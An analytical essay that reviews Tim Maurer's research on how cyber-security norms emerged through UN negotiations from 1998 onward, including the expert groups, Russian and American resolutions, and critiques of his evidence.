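# Tim Maurer on how cyber norms emerged at the United Nations

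## What did Maurer's 2011 paper ask, and what concepts did it use?

Since 1998, United Nations member states have negotiated over how governments may use computer networks against each other and how to cooperate against cybercrime. Maurer (2011), in *Cyber Norm Emergence at the United Nations*, traced the first thirteen years of those talks. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School, published the work as a discussion paper in September 2011. Maurer argued that norms, meaning shared standards of proper conduct, were emerging among states slowly, though quickly by the standards of international relations. He began with 1998 because Russia introduced its first draft resolution on the subject at the UN that year, and because Internet use was starting to grow exponentially at about the same time.

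Tim Maurer did the research as a fellow at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, which hosted him in the summer of 2010. He later worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, headed research for the New America Foundation's cybersecurity initiative, and in 2015 joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he co-directed the Cyber Policy Initiative. In December 2019 he defended his doctoral thesis, *Cyberspace and International Relations*, at the Freie Universität Berlin. He served in the Biden administration from 2021 to 2023, as senior counselor to the Secretary of Homeland Security and as a director at the National Security Council, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's profile, *Tim Maurer*. The World Economic Forum's page, *Tim Maurer*, lists him as senior director for cybersecurity policy at Microsoft.

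In his 2011 paper, Maurer asked what UN member states and UN organisations had been doing about cyber-security, and why they had done so much in some years and gone backwards in others. The second question arose from the odd history of Russia's resolution in the General Assembly, which passed it every year without a vote until 2004. The United States then voted against it four years in a row, but co-sponsored it in 2010. Maurer traced such shifts through two sets of talks, a "politico-military" stream on conflict between states and an "economic" stream on cyber-crime.

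### The norm life cycle

Maurer took his theory from the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, whose *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a habit, because people who break a norm meet disapproval and usually expect it. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a norm even when a state breaks it. When the United States kept land mines in South Korea, for example, it felt obliged to explain why, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat that explanation as evidence that a norm against mines was forming.

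In a 2017 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, Finnemore stresses that a norm also has to be an expectation shared by some relevant group, so working out a good rule and announcing it is not enough to create one. She also distinguishes norms from principles. "Information ought to be free" is a principle because it does not specify who must do what.

These tests seem to weaken the first examples that Maurer gives of emerging cyber norms. He took them from a book by Richard Clarke, who had coordinated cyber-security at the White House, and Robert Knake. The Clinton and Bush administrations both shied away from hacking into financial systems, even to go after terrorists, and American planners kept a list of targets they did not intend to hit. Maurer reads this as an early sign of norm emergence. That reading seems generous, because one government's private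 restraint might come from fear for its own banks, and if nobody announces the restraint, there are no stated justifications to study. Maurer does add that such limits would constrain cyber warfare only if other states shared them.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, and a different mechanism drives each.

The first stage is emergence, which works through persuasion. People with strong ideas about proper conduct, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to win over a first group of states. Their standard example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutrals. He had to argue against the older view that captured medical staff were spoils of war. Much of a norm entrepreneur's work is therefore framing, or finding names and descriptions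 that make an accepted practice look wrong.

Most of the successful cases that Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed involved both norm entrepreneurs and an organisational platform, meaning a body through which the entrepreneurs could promote the norm. Campaigners may build a platform for a single cause or work through a standing organisation such as the UN, whose other work then influences the norm. A norm usually also has to be built into international rules or organisations before it can spread widely, though women's suffrage spread without this.

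If enough states adopt the norm, the process reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one will. Their rule of thumb is that tipping rarely happens before one-third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage reached that threshold in 1930, with twenty states, and the ban on anti-personnel mines reached it in May 1997, with sixty. The UN had 192 members when Maurer did his research, so a third would have been 64.

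Which states adopt the norm also matters. Some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support for the ban counted for more than that of a country with no mines to give up. But critical states need not be unanimous, and the mine ban spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. For a norm against cyber-attacks, the critical states would presumably be those best able to carry them out. Maurer recalled in his thesis that in 2010 experts usually named the United States, Russia, China, France and Israel.

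After the tipping point, the norm enters a cascade, in which states that have adopted it press the others to follow. They use praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions or rewards, and governments give way because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. Domestic pressure matters much less than before. Until 1930, for example, no country gave women the vote without a strong domestic suffrage movement, but after that countries did so without such pressure. It took more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 for the first twenty states to give women the vote, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

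The last stage is internalization, when people stop arguing about the norm and comply almost automatically, mainly because of professional training and repetition. Few people today debate whether women should vote or whether medics deserve protection in war. But many norms never reach this stage. Temperance, for example, never reached a tipping point, even though many of its campaigners also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

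Maurer placed cyber norms in the first stage, though he also saw signs of movement towards a cascade. The model suits his first question well because it directs attention to entrepreneurs and platforms. But Maurer says outright that it does not explain the ups and downs, which are the subject of his second question. This is a large gap, so he also looked to relations between governments, changes of administration and headline cyber incidents.

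### Who does what at the United Nations

The UN's procedures matter to Maurer's account because he treats it as the main platform for emerging cyber norms. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, does much of its work in six committees. A government submits a draft resolution to one of them, the committee negotiates the text, and the full Assembly then adopts it at its annual session. By 2011, three committees had dealt with cyber-security: the First (disarmament and international security), the Second (economic and financial) and the Third (social, humanitarian and cultural).

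Governments can signal their positions on a draft resolution in several ways. They can co-sponsor it, which means jointly proposing it. They can let it pass without a vote, which shows only that no state objected strongly enough to insist on one. Or they can force a recorded vote, as first happened to the Russian draft in October 2005, when the United States cast the only vote against it. The choice of verb also matters. In 2002, an American draft in the Second Committee called for the Assembly to adopt a set of "principles" on cyber-security, but the final text only "takes note of" some "elements". Maurer says this watered down the draft, but he still counts the elements as a first attempt at consensus on basic principles.

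The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on a difficult subject. The first such group on cyber-security had members from fifteen states, including Jordan, Mali and Belarus as well as the big powers. Despite their title, the experts speak for their governments. The American member, Michele Markoff, came from the State Department, and the chairman, Andrey Krutskikh, from the Russian foreign ministry. A group can issue a report only by consensus, so any member can block one. This makes failure likely, but it also means that a finished report has the agreement of rival states. The first group met three times and ended in 2005 without a report. A second group, again with Markoff as a member and Krutskikh as chairman, agreed on one in 2010.

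All of these people are diplomats or other government officials. The UN also has its own staff, international civil servants who carry out what governments decide. Maurer illustrates the difference by noting that diplomats travel on their own countries' passports, while UN staff travel on blue UN ones. He sided with Finnemore and Michael Barnett, who found that such bureaucracies often pursue their own goals and have real power to define problems and spread norms. On their view, a UN official can be a norm entrepreneur just as a government can. An older view in political science treated the staff as agents who do what the member states tell them.

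### Soft law

A General Assembly resolution on cyber-security is a recommendation and does not by itself bind states. Treaties bind the states that join them, and customary international law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, is also binding. Maurer classes such resolutions as soft law. Following the legal scholar Alan Boyle, he describes soft law as written commitments that states design to influence what other states do. These commitments consist of general norms or principles, are not binding, and are not readily enforceable by any court or tribunal.

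One reason Maurer gives for governments to choose soft law, which nobody can enforce, is that it suits a subject that is still changing. He takes this point from the lawyer Hartmut Hillgenberg. States can start with a loose agreement, add to it in stages, and perhaps turn it into a treaty once they understand the problem better. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Finnemore adds that many Western governments and firms think treaty-making is too slow for this field, and that officials in Washington fear locking in a bad result. A political agreement also doesn't need ratification by the US Senate.

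Making an agreement legally binding may achieve less than one would expect. Finnemore points to human rights treaties that governments sign but do not implement; Saudi Arabia, for example, is a party to the convention on discrimination against women. The same caution applies to soft law, because a resolution is a text, while a norm is an expectation that people hold, and either can exist without the other. UN resolutions are therefore indirect evidence for the norms that Maurer was looking for.

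### A worked example: the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency in Geneva that is older than the UN itself and has a large technical staff working on telecommunications standards. Maurer singles it out because it was both a platform and an entrepreneur.

As a platform, the ITU did what states asked, which fits the older picture of an agent with a mandate. At the 2005 World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis, governments made the ITU responsible for "building confidence and security" in the use of information technology. Hamadoun Touré, its Secretary-General, responded in 2007 with a Global Cybersecurity Agenda, and a group of experts produced a report on topics including model laws and technical measures.

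Touré went further at a conference in Hyderabad in 2010, where he proposed that states take a "no first attack vow" for cyberspace and stop sheltering attackers on their territory. In 2011 the ITU and the World Federation of Scientists, a private body, published *The Quest for Cyber Peace*, which included five principles from Touré. One would commit every country not to be the first to launch a cyber attack on another. Henning Wegener, a retired German ambassador who chaired the Federation's panel on information security, openly described the phrase "cyber peace" as an "attempt to delegitimize cyberwar through reversing the perspective", and he thought its definition had to stay somewhat open-ended. This is framing as Finnemore and Sikkink describe it. The Federation also used the ITU to reach governments, and Touré used the Federation's publication to develop his case.

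It is unclear how independent Touré was. Maurer argues that the initiative probably went beyond what member states had intended in Tunis. The Federation's Erice Statement of 1982 calls on governments to reduce or lift restrictions on the free flow of information, which Moscow would not have welcomed. But Maurer also reports talk that the ITU was under Russian and Chinese influence, some of it based on little more than Touré having studied in Russia. He treats this as anecdote and leaves it for others to investigate. The vow doesn't settle the question either, because a promise not to attack first has something in common with the arms control that Russia wanted, but Clarke and Knake, both Americans, had suggested a similar pledge.

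Either way, the vow did not get far along the norm life cycle in the period Maurer studied. It had a norm entrepreneur and a platform, and it specified who should refrain from what. But Touré proposed it in a speech and never put it to member states as a formal request, so it was still a candidate for a norm.

### Method and its limits

Maurer relied mainly on process-tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events in enough detail to see what led to what. He used UN documents, secondary literature and interviews with UN officials, who asked for anonymity. Most UN bodies had only a few people working on cyber-security, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had just one full-time, so almost any detail would have identified them. Maurer backed up most of what they told him with published material and otherwise required at least two sources, but readers cannot check the interviews themselves.

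Maurer limited the paper to negotiations in the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and in bodies directly under them. It leaves out the internal politics of the ITU's governing body, which is a pity given how much the ITU matters to the argument. He does not claim to have a general measure of norm emergence.

The more serious gap is in the evidence about governments' motives. The interviews that Maurer describes were with UN officials, so he relied on public documents, press reports and the writings of people like Clarke for the thinking inside governments. A better source was available. Since 1998 the First Committee's resolutions had invited governments to send the Secretary-General their views on information security, and a number of them did. Finnemore and Sikkink recommend studying this kind of statement, because in it states explain and justify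 what they think proper. Maurer saw that the statements held "a wealth of information" and put them at the top of his list for future research.

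## What did the paper find, and does its evidence show norms emerging?

Maurer's main evidence comes from the General Assembly's First Committee. He divides its cyber talks into three phases: a start between 1998 and 2004, a step backwards between 2005 and 2008, and a recovery from 2009.

### 1998 to 2004: Russia proposes, the West hesitates

In September 1998 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate a draft resolution on information technology and international security. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December, as resolution 53/70. Russia got the first mention of the military potential of information technology, with a warning that its use might threaten international stability, and the United States got a reference to preventing cyber-crime and cyber-terrorism. The Assembly also invited governments to send in their views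 on definitions and on "international principles", which might have led towards a treaty.

Russia wanted that treaty as a form of arms control. Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, whom Maurer cites, thought Moscow really feared an arms race with the United States. Experts at the Russian defence ministry observed that the Americans, as leaders in the field, had little reason to accept limits. Richard Clarke, who had rejected the Russian proposal on behalf of the White House, later conceded that the United States had blocked cyber arms control almost single-handedly. American officials preferred cooperation between police forces, and in later years argued that the law on ordinary weapons should also cover computer attacks. They also worried that Russia and China could evade a treaty by using third parties.

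The United States and European governments also suspected that Russia would use a treaty on information security to restrict information. Ford pointed to the weight Russian doctrine gives to controlling the mass media. Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, called the arms-control campaign disingenuous and thought Russia cared more about dissidents organising online. He would still have accepted the offer, to start talks on mutual restraint.

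Little happened for some years. The UN's disarmament research institute held a two-day meeting in Geneva in August 1999, where more than seventy participants already discussed how hard it is to tell who is behind an attack. Russia reintroduced its draft resolution every autumn as the only sponsor, and a few governments sent in their views. In 2011 Maurer called this phase "First Steps Towards Cyber Norms". In a German-language retelling in *Cybersicherheit in einem komplexen Umfeld*, Maurer (2016) wrote instead that the resolution lay dormant, which seems the better description.

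### 2005 to 2008: one vote against

The first GGE, the expert group of 2004 and 2005, failed because its members disagreed about law. A. A. Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation, wrote that the main stumbling block was whether existing international law, including the humanitarian law that applies in war, sufficiently covered hostile uses of information technology. This was another form of the treaty dispute, since a government that thinks existing law is enough sees no need for a new treaty.

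On 28 October 2005 the United States forced the first recorded vote on the Russian draft and lost by 163 to 1. In December the full Assembly adopted it by 177 to 1. Maurer links the American vote to a historic low in relations between Washington and the UN after that year's failed World Summit. The committee's verbatim record for the same day (United Nations, 2005) supports this, as the United States also cast the only vote against a text on openness in outer space and another on small arms.

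But the American vote may have been about procedure. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy's *2005 First Committee Resolutions* (2005), the American delegation apparently gave no reason for its vote, and it most disliked a request for a second expert group in 2009, which it considered a waste of time and money. If so, the vote is weak evidence of how the United States thought states should behave.

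In 2006, China, Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan co-sponsored Russia's draft resolution, and other countries followed. Maurer notes the irony that American opposition helped turn a Russian resolution into a multilateral one. "Cyber-war" made front-page news in 2007, when attackers flooded Estonian networks with traffic, and again in 2008, during the war between Russia and Georgia.

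### 2009 to 2011: agreement, and an old quarrel

Barack Obama took office in January 2009 and sought a "reset" with Russia and a better relationship with the UN. That October the First Committee again adopted the Russian draft without a vote. In November a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council led a delegation to Washington for talks on cyber-security. In January 2010 the Americans circulated a position paper meant to bring the sides closer.

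The second GGE held four sessions between November 2009 and July 2010. Eleven of its fifteen countries had sat in the first group, as the United Nations membership list shows; Estonia, Israel, Italy and Qatar replaced Jordan, Malaysia, Mali and Mexico. This time the experts agreed on a report. They described threats to information security as among the most serious of the century, named criminals, terrorists and states as possible culprits, and acknowledged that states were developing cyber-warfare capabilities. They made five recommendations:

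- further dialogue among states on norms for their use of information technology, to reduce collective risk and protect critical infrastructure
- measures to build confidence and reduce risk, including exchanges of views on the use of the technology in conflict
- exchanges of information on national laws, strategies and best practices
- ways to support less developed countries in building up their capacity
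- work on common terms and definitions

The experts recommended discussing norms but did not propose any. The United Nations Secretary-General was equally cautious in his foreword, writing that "we have only begun to develop the norms, laws and modes of cooperation" that are needed.

In 2016 Maurer presented the creation of this second group as another sign of the change that came with the new American administration, but the group's mandate predated Obama's election. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010), the Secretary-General set up the group under paragraph 4 of the 2005 resolution, which the United States had voted against. Obama's election may explain why the experts could agree, but the group would have been due in 2009 anyway.

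In October 2010 the United States co-sponsored the Russian draft for the first time. Maurer compares its wording with that of 1998 and finds two main changes. The 2010 draft no longer included an invitation to work on definitions, and it replaced "international principles" with "international concepts" and "possible measures". The softer wording may have made co-sponsorship easier, but it can't explain the timing, because Disarmament Diplomacy had already described the 2005 resolution in terms of "relevant international concepts" and possible measures, and the United States opposed that one. Definitions also remained part of the talks and came back in the experts' fifth recommendation.

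The old dispute resumed within a year. In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the Secretary-General a draft of a voluntary "International code of conduct for information security". States that joined would pledge not to use information technology for hostile activities or acts of aggression, and not to spread "information weapons". They would also help to curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". People would be free to seek and share information as long as they complied with national laws.

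Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations identified two points likely to cause controversy. One pledge, on supply chains, supported each country's "independent control" of its information technology, which was hard to reconcile with Internet freedom. The code also gave governments the central role in running the Internet, although companies and civil society had traditionally had a large role. Maurer counts such proposals among the signs that norms were moving towards a cascade, the stage at which they spread rapidly. The proposals could equally show that the two camps wanted different norms. The clauses on content matched what Western governments had suspected in 1998.

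### The economic stream

The roles were almost reversed in the talks on cyber-crime, where the United States was the sponsor and Russia was at first a supporter. In 2000 the United States and 38 other countries introduced a resolution in the Third Committee on "combating the criminal misuse of information technologies", and 19 more countries joined them. A follow-up resolution in 2001 had 82 sponsors. Russia co-sponsored both resolutions, but China did not co-sponsor either. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote.

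In the second resolution, the Assembly deferred further discussion until the Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice had done its own work. This smaller body, which reports to the Economic and Social Council, moved slowly. Maurer searched its annual reports for relevant words and found that "cyber" first appears in 2002, twice, and is missing again in 2003. One speaker called for a UN convention against cyber-crime in 2004, and several did in 2010, the first year in which cyber-crime was a prominent theme. Meanwhile, the Council dealt with identity fraud, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs with the sale of drugs online.

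The main dispute was over the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that the Council of Europe had drawn up and opened to countries outside Europe. The United States ratified it and wanted others to join. Russia refused because it objected to letting foreign police search computers across its borders. In 2007, an expert group concluded that existing treaties were enough to deal with identity crime. But delegates at a UN crime congress in Salvador, Brazil, in April 2010 could not agree on whether to have a new cybercrime treaty, so they asked for another expert group to study the problem. Representatives of 78 countries attended its first meeting in Vienna in January 2011.

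Three resolutions on a "global culture of cyber-security", from 2002, 2003 and 2009, connected the two streams. The United States took the subject to the Second Committee after the Third Committee had dropped cyber-crime, and the three resolutions refer to those of both the First and the Third Committees. The 2002 resolution has an annex of nine elements, including awareness, ethics and risk assessment. The 2003 resolution has eleven elements on protecting critical information infrastructure, which came out of a meeting of G8 ministers. The 2009 resolution offers governments a voluntary checklist.

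These texts come closer to norms than anything the First Committee adopted, because the annexes specify who should do what. For example, participants "should share information about threats and vulnerabilities". Most of this is good security practice, though, and has little to do with what one state may do to another. Agreement on values was also limited. The 2002 annex includes the free flow of information under the heading of democracy, but in 2009 the negotiators deleted a passage on freedom of expression from the main text.

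### What the numbers can show

Maurer charts norm emergence in the First Committee with a single trend line that combines the number of co-sponsors and the pattern of votes. The line rises gently from 1998, drops sharply in 2005, climbs again during the years of American opposition and steepens after 2009. He calls this a very basic model and gives no rule for combining the two measures, which matters because they moved in opposite directions between 2005 and 2008.

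A line based only on the number of sponsors would stay at one until 2005, jump to nine in 2006 and reach its highest point in 2010 without ever falling. One based only on votes would start at full consensus, fall one country short for four years and then return to consensus. Neither shows the gradual rise before 2005, which Maurer bases on the fact that the resolution kept coming back.

The sharp drop in 2005 makes sense only if one American vote outweighs 177 others. That is defensible, because the United States, widely seen as the leading cyber power, was a critical state in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. But sponsors should then be weighted the same way, and most of Russia's new co-sponsors in 2006 were small former Soviet republics.

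Maurer wrote in 2011 that three dozen countries besides Russia had co-sponsored the 2010 draft, but in 2016 put the number at 26. According to the committee's own report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2010), 28 countries introduced the draft, including Russia and the United States, and eight joined later. That makes 36 sponsors with Russia, or 35 without it. One gets 26 only by also leaving out the United States and the eight that joined later.

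Thirty-six is just under 19 per cent of the 192 members, well short of the rough tipping point of one-third. The list looks better when judged by who was on it, since it included the United States, Russia and China. It did not include France or Israel, which experts at the time also named as leading cyber powers.

It wasn't a remarkable number by the committee's standards either. In the list of 2005 drafts compiled by the disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will, a resolution on a code of conduct against ballistic missile proliferation has about a hundred sponsors. The other cyber resolutions in Maurer's paper provide an even more awkward comparison:

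| Year | Committee | Subject | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Third | Criminal misuse of information technology | 58 |
| 2001 | Third | Criminal misuse of information technology | 82 |
| 2002 | Second | Global culture of cyber-security | 40 |
| 2003 | Second | Global culture and critical infrastructure | 69 |
| 2005 | First | Information security | 1 |
| 2006 | First | Information security | 9 |
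| 2009 | Second | Global culture and critical infrastructure | 40 |
| 2010 | First | Information security | 36 |

The number of sponsors a resolution attracts is probably a better guide to how widely a government canvassed, and how little the text would require of its supporters, than to the strength of a norm. By sponsor count, the norm against cyber-crime would have passed the one-third mark in 2001, but that year the Assembly handed the subject to a commission that barely mentioned it for most of the decade.

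### Support for a text and expectations about conduct

More seriously, even a long list of sponsors might not reveal a shared expectation. In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), Finnemore and the legal scholar Duncan Hollis complain that people who promote cyber norms treat them as products and concentrate on the wording. They think it also matters who accepts a norm, and where, when and how they come to accept it.

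The 2010 resolution has trouble passing even the simpler test of wording. In its operative paragraphs, the Assembly calls on states to keep considering threats, invites them to send in their views, requests a new expert group for 2012 and puts the item on the next year's agenda. None of this sets rules for what a government may do to another country's computers. North Korea, Syria and the United States could all sponsor the text without giving anything up, and any of them could have launched a cyber-attack the next day without breaking it. They agreed on an agenda, which was some progress after years of refusal, but they did not yet have a shared expectation about conduct.

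Maurer acknowledges the limits of his two measures and suggests several qualitative ones. Researchers could look at what a resolution contains, how strong its verbs are, whether it has principles attached, whether an expert group forms and manages to report, and how many UN bodies work on the subject. Some of these are better evidence. Verbs, for example, show how strongly governments approve, because UN usage ranks "welcomes" above "takes note of". In the 2010 text, the Assembly welcomed the experts' "effective work" but only took note of their recommendations. By Maurer's scale, governments approved more strongly of the process than of its content.

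The number of UN bodies involved mostly measures attention to the issue. At least half a dozen had become involved by 2011, especially in the preceding five years, and some had their own reasons for doing so. The working group on terrorist use of the Internet, for example, grew out of the response to the September 2001 attacks. It surveyed 31 governments, reported in 2009 that there was "not yet an obvious terrorist threat in the area", and doubted that the UN needed to act.

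Public condemnation of an actual attack, or a suspected government's attempt to justify itself, would have been a more direct sign of shared expectations than a list of sponsors. Maurer notes that the Security Council passed no resolution on the attacks on Estonia in 2007 or on Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and that its 2008 resolution on Georgia left out the cyber aspect. This is weak evidence against a norm, since any permanent member can veto a resolution.

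Maurer writes in his conclusion that norms were "slowly emerging", and then that the past decade had shown "an astonishing rate of norm emergence" by the usual timelines of international relations. The two are compatible if he means slow in absolute terms and fast by comparison, but he doesn't make the comparison. The first claim is easier to defend. Women's suffrage took eighty years or more to reach its tipping point, but by then it had become law in twenty states, whereas thirteen years of cyber talks had produced a shared agenda and some annexes.

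### Why the talks went up and down

Maurer suggests two causes for the swings. One is relations between the main governments, which can shift when a new administration takes office. The other is outside events that change how senior officials see the problem, above all the cyber incidents that made headlines from 2007 on.

The cyber incidents in Estonia and Georgia and the change of American government are both plausible explanations for why the United States stopped voting against the draft in October 2009. But the incidents and the election all fell within the previous two and a half years. With only one reversal by one country, we can't separate their effects, because there is no case in which the incidents happened without a change of government soon after, or in which the government changed without the incidents.

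The Bush administration voted no in the autumn that followed the attacks on Estonia, and it voted no again after the war in Georgia. This suggests that the incidents were not enough by themselves to change American policy, at least not quickly. They may still have made the subject more urgent for the people who took over in 2009.

A change of administration doesn't explain the downturn, however. George W. Bush had been president since 2001, and his diplomats let the Russian draft through for four years, including the 2003 resolution that set up the first expert group. They turned against it only after that group had failed and Russia wanted another. This timing fits the complaint about wasted time and money at least as well as it fits the generally poor relations between Washington and the UN. By October 2009 the second group was about to meet, so there was less left to oppose. Yet a year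 later the United States co-sponsored a request for a third group, which suggests that its view of such groups had changed as well. Finding out why would require evidence from inside the American government, not just votes and sponsor lists.

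## How did Maurer's view of the expert groups change between 2013 and 2020?

The third GGE met in 2012 and 2013 and seemed to settle the question that the first had broken down over. In June 2013 its fifteen members, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. In his 2016 German article, Maurer treats this as the first substantive breakthrough. Several governments had wanted new law for cyberspace, and the talks could now move from whether existing law applies to how it applies.

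The experts also drew some duties from that law. In *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues*, Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), Estonia's member of a later group, picks out three she thinks still matter. States must meet their obligations for wrongful acts attributable to them, must not use proxies to commit such acts, and should try to stop non-state actors from using their territory for unlawful cyber activity. Maurer, who wrote a book about hackers working for governments, noted in his thesis that the term "proxies" had no agreed definition.

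The fourth group, in 2014 and 2015, had twenty members and worked under worse conditions. (The German article once mistakenly calls it the fifth.) Russia and the West had fallen out over Ukraine, and Edward Snowden had exposed American cyber-espionage. Halfway through, some members put the chance of agreement at 50 per cent. But in July 2015 the group agreed on a report with eleven voluntary, non-binding norms for peacetime.

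One of the eleven norms is that a state "should not conduct or knowingly support" cyber activity that breaches its international legal obligations and either deliberately damages critical infrastructure or hinders its use in serving the public. Another is that a state should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, which deal with computer attacks, or use its own teams for malicious international activity. States should also not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. Under other norms, governments should respect human rights online, help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, protect supply chains, limit the spread of malicious tools, and disclose software vulnerabilities responsibly.

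Unlike the 2010 resolution, these norms address what a government should not do to another country's computers. But the norm on critical infrastructure applies only to activity that already violates international law, and the experts added that the norms do not prohibit anything the law otherwise permits. A government can therefore accept the norm and continue an operation it considers lawful.

The 2015 report also never names international humanitarian law, although it lists that law's principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, one expert had argued that citing the law would legitimise the military use of cyberspace, a long-standing Chinese argument.

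### The optimism of 2016, and the doubts

Maurer gave his most confident account of these events in *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* (Healey and Maurer, 2016), a brief for a policy forum at Columbia University that he wrote with Jason Healey, a scholar there. They thought one could call 2015 "the Year of Global Cyber Norms", and divided the diplomacy into contestation, translation, emergence and "internationalization".

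Contestation was the dispute over whether existing law and norms apply to cyberspace at all. Healey and Maurer thought it had ended with the 2013 report, especially over humanitarian law, though they allowed that it might occasionally resurface. Translation meant working out how the existing rules apply. Their main example was the Tallinn Manual of 2013, in which Western lawyers working under the auspices of a NATO cyber-defence centre examined the law on the use of force in detail.

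They dated emergence to May 2015, when US Secretary of State John Kerry proposed five norms in a speech in Seoul. Internationalization followed as governments wrote such norms into agreements with each other. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the American nor the Chinese government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies an advantage. Xi made a similar deal with Britain in October. In November, the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopted the same commitment and endorsed the experts' report.

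"Internationalization" is different from "internalization", the last stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, because a norm can appear in any number of communiqués without changing how governments behave. Healey and Maurer left internalization as a task for the future.

Parts of this account seem too simple. Healey and Maurer wrote that Kerry's speech "lit a spark", but the fourth GGE had begun work in 2014 and finished two months after the speech, so Kerry can hardly have started its negotiations. It is also hard to see why the experts couldn't mention humanitarian law by name in 2015 if the dispute over it had ended in 2013.

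Healey and Maurer gave six overlapping reasons for the progress of 2015. Cyber-attacks were getting worse, so the main powers saw stability as in their interest. Obama and Xi took a personal interest in the subject. Leaders wanted successful summits, and China came ready to make deals. Governments chose at least some norms that would suit almost every state. Diplomats, especially at the State Department, worked long hours. And states gave up little by accepting the norms, because a state that breaks one can often plausibly deny it.

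The last reason weakens the case for calling 2015 a success. If governments accepted the norms because nobody could easily prove a breach, their acceptance is weak evidence of what they will do. Healey and Maurer recognised this and called implementation the most pressing new question. They expected leaders who broke public promises to at least damage their reputations. Michele Markoff, the lead American negotiator, told them that states could at first sign up "with no real penalty", and that punishment might follow once the norms had become common practice.

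Maurer was more guarded in the German article. The General Assembly had only "welcomed" the 2015 report and had not adopted its recommendations as a resolution, so he thought the recommendations had hardly any legal force, even as soft law. Carrying them out would depend on political will and on whether the different parts of a government acted consistently. He also asked what difference it made that the experts had written "should not" rather than "must not".

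Maurer's test case was a power cut in western Ukraine in December 2015, five months after the experts' report. It lasted only hours, but it was the first known blackout caused by malware during a conflict. Maurer asked what the consequences would be if a state had sponsored it. He saw a widening gap between diplomats' achievements and the worsening security situation.

By December 2016, Maurer expected the fifth GGE, which had started work that September, to agree on a report by mid-2017 (Maurer 2016, *UN Body Considers International Cyber Norms*). He thought the American and Chinese governments could agree even on sensitive issues and would then keep their word. He was less sure of Russia, whose actions in Ukraine and elsewhere had raised doubts about its sincerity.

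In the same article, Maurer quoted Eviatar Matania, the head of Israel's National Cyber Bureau, who said that a norm against attacking critical infrastructure "sounds great", but that every nation defines the term differently and "some will define everything as critical". This is a serious problem for a norm that relies on disapproval, because the attacker and the victim can disagree about whether the target was covered. Maurer added that if the companies that run power grids have never heard of the norm and do not report attacks, nobody can tell whether states are observing it.

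### Why the fifth group failed

The fifth group, now with 25 members, ended in June 2017 without a report. Its members disagreed about whether humanitarian law applies to cyber-attacks and whether a state may use force in self-defence against one. They also disagreed about countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another's wrongful act. According to Just Security's *Norm Skepticism in Cyberspace*, Russia, China, Cuba and several other states opposed references to self-defence and humanitarian law. Cuba argued that accepting humanitarian law "would legitimize a scenario of war and military actions". The Americans accused the Cubans of trying to undo what earlier groups had agreed.

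Maurer returned to the causes with three co-authors in *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020). They blame a combination of the group's larger size, worse relations between the great powers, and states that appeared to go back on their commitment to international law. They report that Cuba and Russia in particular opposed letting states answer cyber-attacks by other means. Tiirmaa-Klaar puts much of the blame on Russian interference in the 2016 American election.

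Size can only be part of the explanation, since Russia and China were also in the smaller groups that reached agreement. In his forecast, Maurer was right to worry about Russia but too hopeful about China.

Some observers thought the process was finished. An article quoted in the ICT4Peace Foundation's *Global Cyber Security Norms* was titled "The End of Cyber Norms". In *The UN GGE is dead*, two researchers at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that rules must be binding and violations punished, and that the GGE had achieved neither. They accepted that norms can be powerful, but thought that norms grow out of long interaction, moral argument and legal practice, which diplomats cannot replace by agreeing on a text. They wanted governments to build customary law through their own conduct, and to set national "red lines" for the most serious attacks.

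The Internet Governance Project (September 2018) argued that recent events had weakened the basis of the whole norms strategy. It described norms as a second-best alternative to treaties, which did not suit the United States and which states could not agree on anyway. Creemers (2017) was less alarmed, writing in *Can the World Agree Upon Cyberspace Norms?* that the process seemed to have hit "another bump in the road".

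### A "temporary pit stop"

Maurer took the calmer view of the failure. In *Outlook on International Cyber Norms*, Maurer and Taylor (2018) called it "more of a temporary pit stop than long-term abandonment". They conceded that most existing commitments were still aspirations, but argued that diplomacy moves "at the speed of decades" and that progress had been remarkable by that standard.

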